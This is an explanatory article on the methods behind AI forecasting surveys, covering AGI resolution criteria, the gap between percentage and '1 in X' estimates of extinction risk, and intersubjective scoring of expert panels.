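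Bouchard also objected that panelists must choose the *best match* among three scenarios and cannot answer "none of these". This objection would apply even if everyone had given a probability. If AI stalled completely, panelists would have to choose "slow", although the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. A world with superb AI scientists but mediocre AI novelists might count as "rapid". A panelist could give a 5% chance to a world much like the rapid scenario and a 15% chance to worlds that fall short of it but are still closer to it than to the moderate one. For that panelist, "rapid" has a 20% chance of being the best match but only a 5% chance of being an accurate description.

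The institute quickly agreed to add the words "best matching". By early December it had also rewritten the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much less useful to someone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was so ambitious that it would raise everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the scenario had already happened. Part of it does look modest now. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. By November 2026, METR was reporting 50% success on software tasks of up to 27 hours, though real freelance jobs may be messier. It is harder to judge whether the scenario's dishwasher robots are modest too. Testing whether the scenario biased the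 answers, regardless of whether it was realistic, would require giving a random half of the panel a version of the question with a lower starting point.

The institute asked how a panel would vote because "Was progress rapid?" fails the clairvoyance test. Even someone who could see 2030 perfectly would have to ask what "rapid" means. A vote gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that the format separates a stubborn person's own view from how they expect the panel to vote. If a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to know what they expect their colleagues to say.

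titotal accepted that scorable questions are valuable but doubted that one question could do both jobs. A forecast that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal's solution is to ask for the person's own probability first, and then for a forecast of the vote. Only the second can be scored, but readers would know what the first meant. The whole dispute concerns one of 18 questions, and the institute maintains that it does not affect the report's main findings.

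### Who decides that AGI exists

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) need a resolution rule for the same reason. The 2022 tournament used two. Forecasters predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists and, in a separate question, when a single AI system would pass four tests: holding up for two hours against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answering questions well across many fields, solving programming problems like those in job interviews, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. LEAP's 2026 question instead depends on whether more than half of its panel agrees that AGI exists under a written definition. The institute based that definition on outperforming strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost.

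Forecasting Bostrom's verdict partly means forecasting his standards. He might announce AGI early because a system impresses him, or wait years because it lacks some ability. The last date in the question is 2100, when he would be 127, so a verdict that late would need a substitute judge.

Asking a panel for a majority view reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but the result depends on who is on the panel when it votes. LEAP's written definition leaves less room for disagreement, though panelists still have to judge whether an AI outperforms, for example, most lawyers on 90% of their useful tasks.

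Technical tests leave the least to opinion, but they can fail to measure what people care about. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a project for a month. Or AI could be doing most office work, but the question would still be open because no company had trained a system on a 1980s video game. Outside bodies can also change a measure that a question relies on, as OpenAI did when it dropped one of the risk categories in the AI Digest survey.

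In an analysis written with the institute, Hadshar collected what the tournament's superforecasters said about several definitions. The last two rows come from a survey conducted after the tournament.

| Event | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- |
| One system passes the four tests | 50% chance by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
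| World output in some year is over 15% above any earlier year's | 3.8% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thought Bostrom announcing AGI by 2050 was more likely than AI being able to replace human labor by 2070. These answers are consistent if the superforecasters expected Bostrom to use a lower standard. But a reader who treats these answers as "AGI timelines" could report either that the group expected AGI around 2060 or that it thought AGI was very unlikely by 2070.

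Some of the difference might come from who answered, since about 30 superforecasters took the first two questions and 78 took the survey. One question, on whether world output would exceed its previous record by 15% before 2100, appeared in both the tournament and the survey with the same wording. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, so the change of setting seems to have mattered little for them. It may have mattered more for AI experts, whose median on that question was 25% when five answered and 5% when 23 did.

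Respondents' answers were also inconsistent. The survey defined "transformative AI" as that same 15% jump in output. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070, but they gave the jump itself a 3% chance by 2100. AI experts gave 15% and 5%. An event cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some people must have responded to the label more than to its definition. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed did something similar when they predicted that all occupations would be automated 69 years after all tasks.

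Metaculus settles its AGI questions with lists of technical tests, and it had two such questions open when the tournament closed on October 31, 2022. The community's median date that day was 2028 for the "weak" version and 2040 for the "strong" one, so the choice of tests moved the forecast by 12 years.

Changes in forecasts are hard to measure when the resolution criteria have changed as well. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that a panel would recognize AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it did, which works out to about 40% by 2047. The estimate roughly doubled in four years. AI progress probably contributed, but nobody knows how much of the increase comes from replacing Bostrom with a panel as the judge. To find out, the institute would have to ask LEAP's superforecasters the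 2022 question.

Forecast dates under different resolution rules can be put in order only when meeting one rule guarantees meeting the other. If a machine that can do every job can by definition do every job interview, the interview rule must be met no later than the job rule. Meeting a rule based on Bostrom's opinion, a panel's vote or a video game doesn't guarantee meeting either of the other two.

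### Small risks as percentages and as odds

When people judge very small risks, the format of the answer can affect their estimates more than the event does. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, includes a survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians in the tournament.

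In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to state the probability of extinction as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

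| Median chance by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance amounts to about 530. A government weighing the cost of prevention would reach opposite conclusions from the two answers.

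The lower answer is not necessarily better, since it implies that a given person is about 50 times as likely to die from lightning as humanity is to die out this century, which is a very confident claim. The examples may have pulled people's answers down, just as percentages may pull them up by making 1% feel like the smallest normal answer. When Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Karger about this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said that when the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to express that.

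People can describe their outlook in words that suggest a much lower probability than the number they give. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked about the chance of AI causing extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and, in Karger's paraphrase, put it at "maybe like 15%".

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it cannot show which had the larger effect. A better design would give some people the lightning example as 0.0003% and ask for a percentage, and give others the "1 in X" format with only ordinary examples, such as the roll of a die. Separating the two effects matters because the "1 in X" format can mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing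 odds with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts. The new format would probably affect them less, because many of the experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters already use tiny probabilities, such as their one-in-a-million estimate for extinction from AI by 2030. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker effect on these groups would still matter. If the new format cut the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate would be about 1 in 33,000.

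Researchers can test which formats give more accurate answers by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, but they can't run that test on extinction. Karger described an early experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point. Until results from larger experiments are available, a survey's median of 2% or 5% for extinction is better read as "unlikely, but worth mentioning" than as a measured quantity.

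### Predicting colleagues and predicting the world

An intersubjective question is resolved by other people's opinions. LEAP's scenario question, for example, depends on what a panel will say in 2030. Other surveys ask participants to predict their colleagues' current answers, which gives a result within days. Karger and colleagues proposed measures of this kind for existential risk, where waiting for the outcome is impractical or impossible. The reasoning is that someone who can predict an accurate crowd's answer probably understands the subject.

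Caviola and Saad (2025) show in *Futures with Digital Minds* that experts can be poor judges of what others in their field think. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer in their own field. Accurate predictions counted towards their pay.

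| Field | People | Average prediction of the field's median | Actual median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues' median by 18 percentage points, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain ($p = 0.01$). Caviola and Saad suggest several possible reasons. Participants may have believed they had special insight, or that most people in their field were too conservative. Researchers who expect digital minds soon may keep quiet about it at work, which makes the view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who forecast early dates, and participants did not allow for that.

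The philosophers and social scientists predicted their colleagues' answers well, but they may just have been lucky. Four of the five groups predicted a median between 30% and 34%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Guessing 33% for every field would have been nearly as accurate for the philosophers as their own predictions. Only the digital minds researchers clearly recognized that their field differed from the rest, and they still guessed too low.

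We can't tell from this whether digital minds will exist by 2040, because the AI experts could be wrong about their colleagues and right about the technology, or the reverse. Even in 2040 there may be no agreed test for subjective experience, so a later vote, which would still measure opinion, might be the only way to settle the question.

Paying people to predict a group's answer can also hide useful disagreement. For example, an AI expert might privately think the chance is 70% but expect the group to say 32%. The payment rewards writing 32%, so anyone who sees only that answer learns nothing about the expert's reasons for 70%. Caviola and Saad avoided this by asking for both numbers, but LEAP's scenario question asked only for the forecast of the vote.

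Intersubjective scores can stand in for accuracy only where the crowd is accurate. LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 10% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. A panelist who predicted that median exactly would have earned a perfect intersubjective score for matching the panel, despite being as wrong as the panel about the mathematics.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who are good at predicting their colleagues' opinions tend to hold particular beliefs. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk, which some readers might take as a reason to trust the lower estimates. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 correlations between this skill and their participants' other answers. Four were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant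 after correcting for the number of tests. With 67 people and only two questions to measure the skill, the survey could have missed a modest relationship, but its results do not suggest that people with this skill share a distinctive view of the future.
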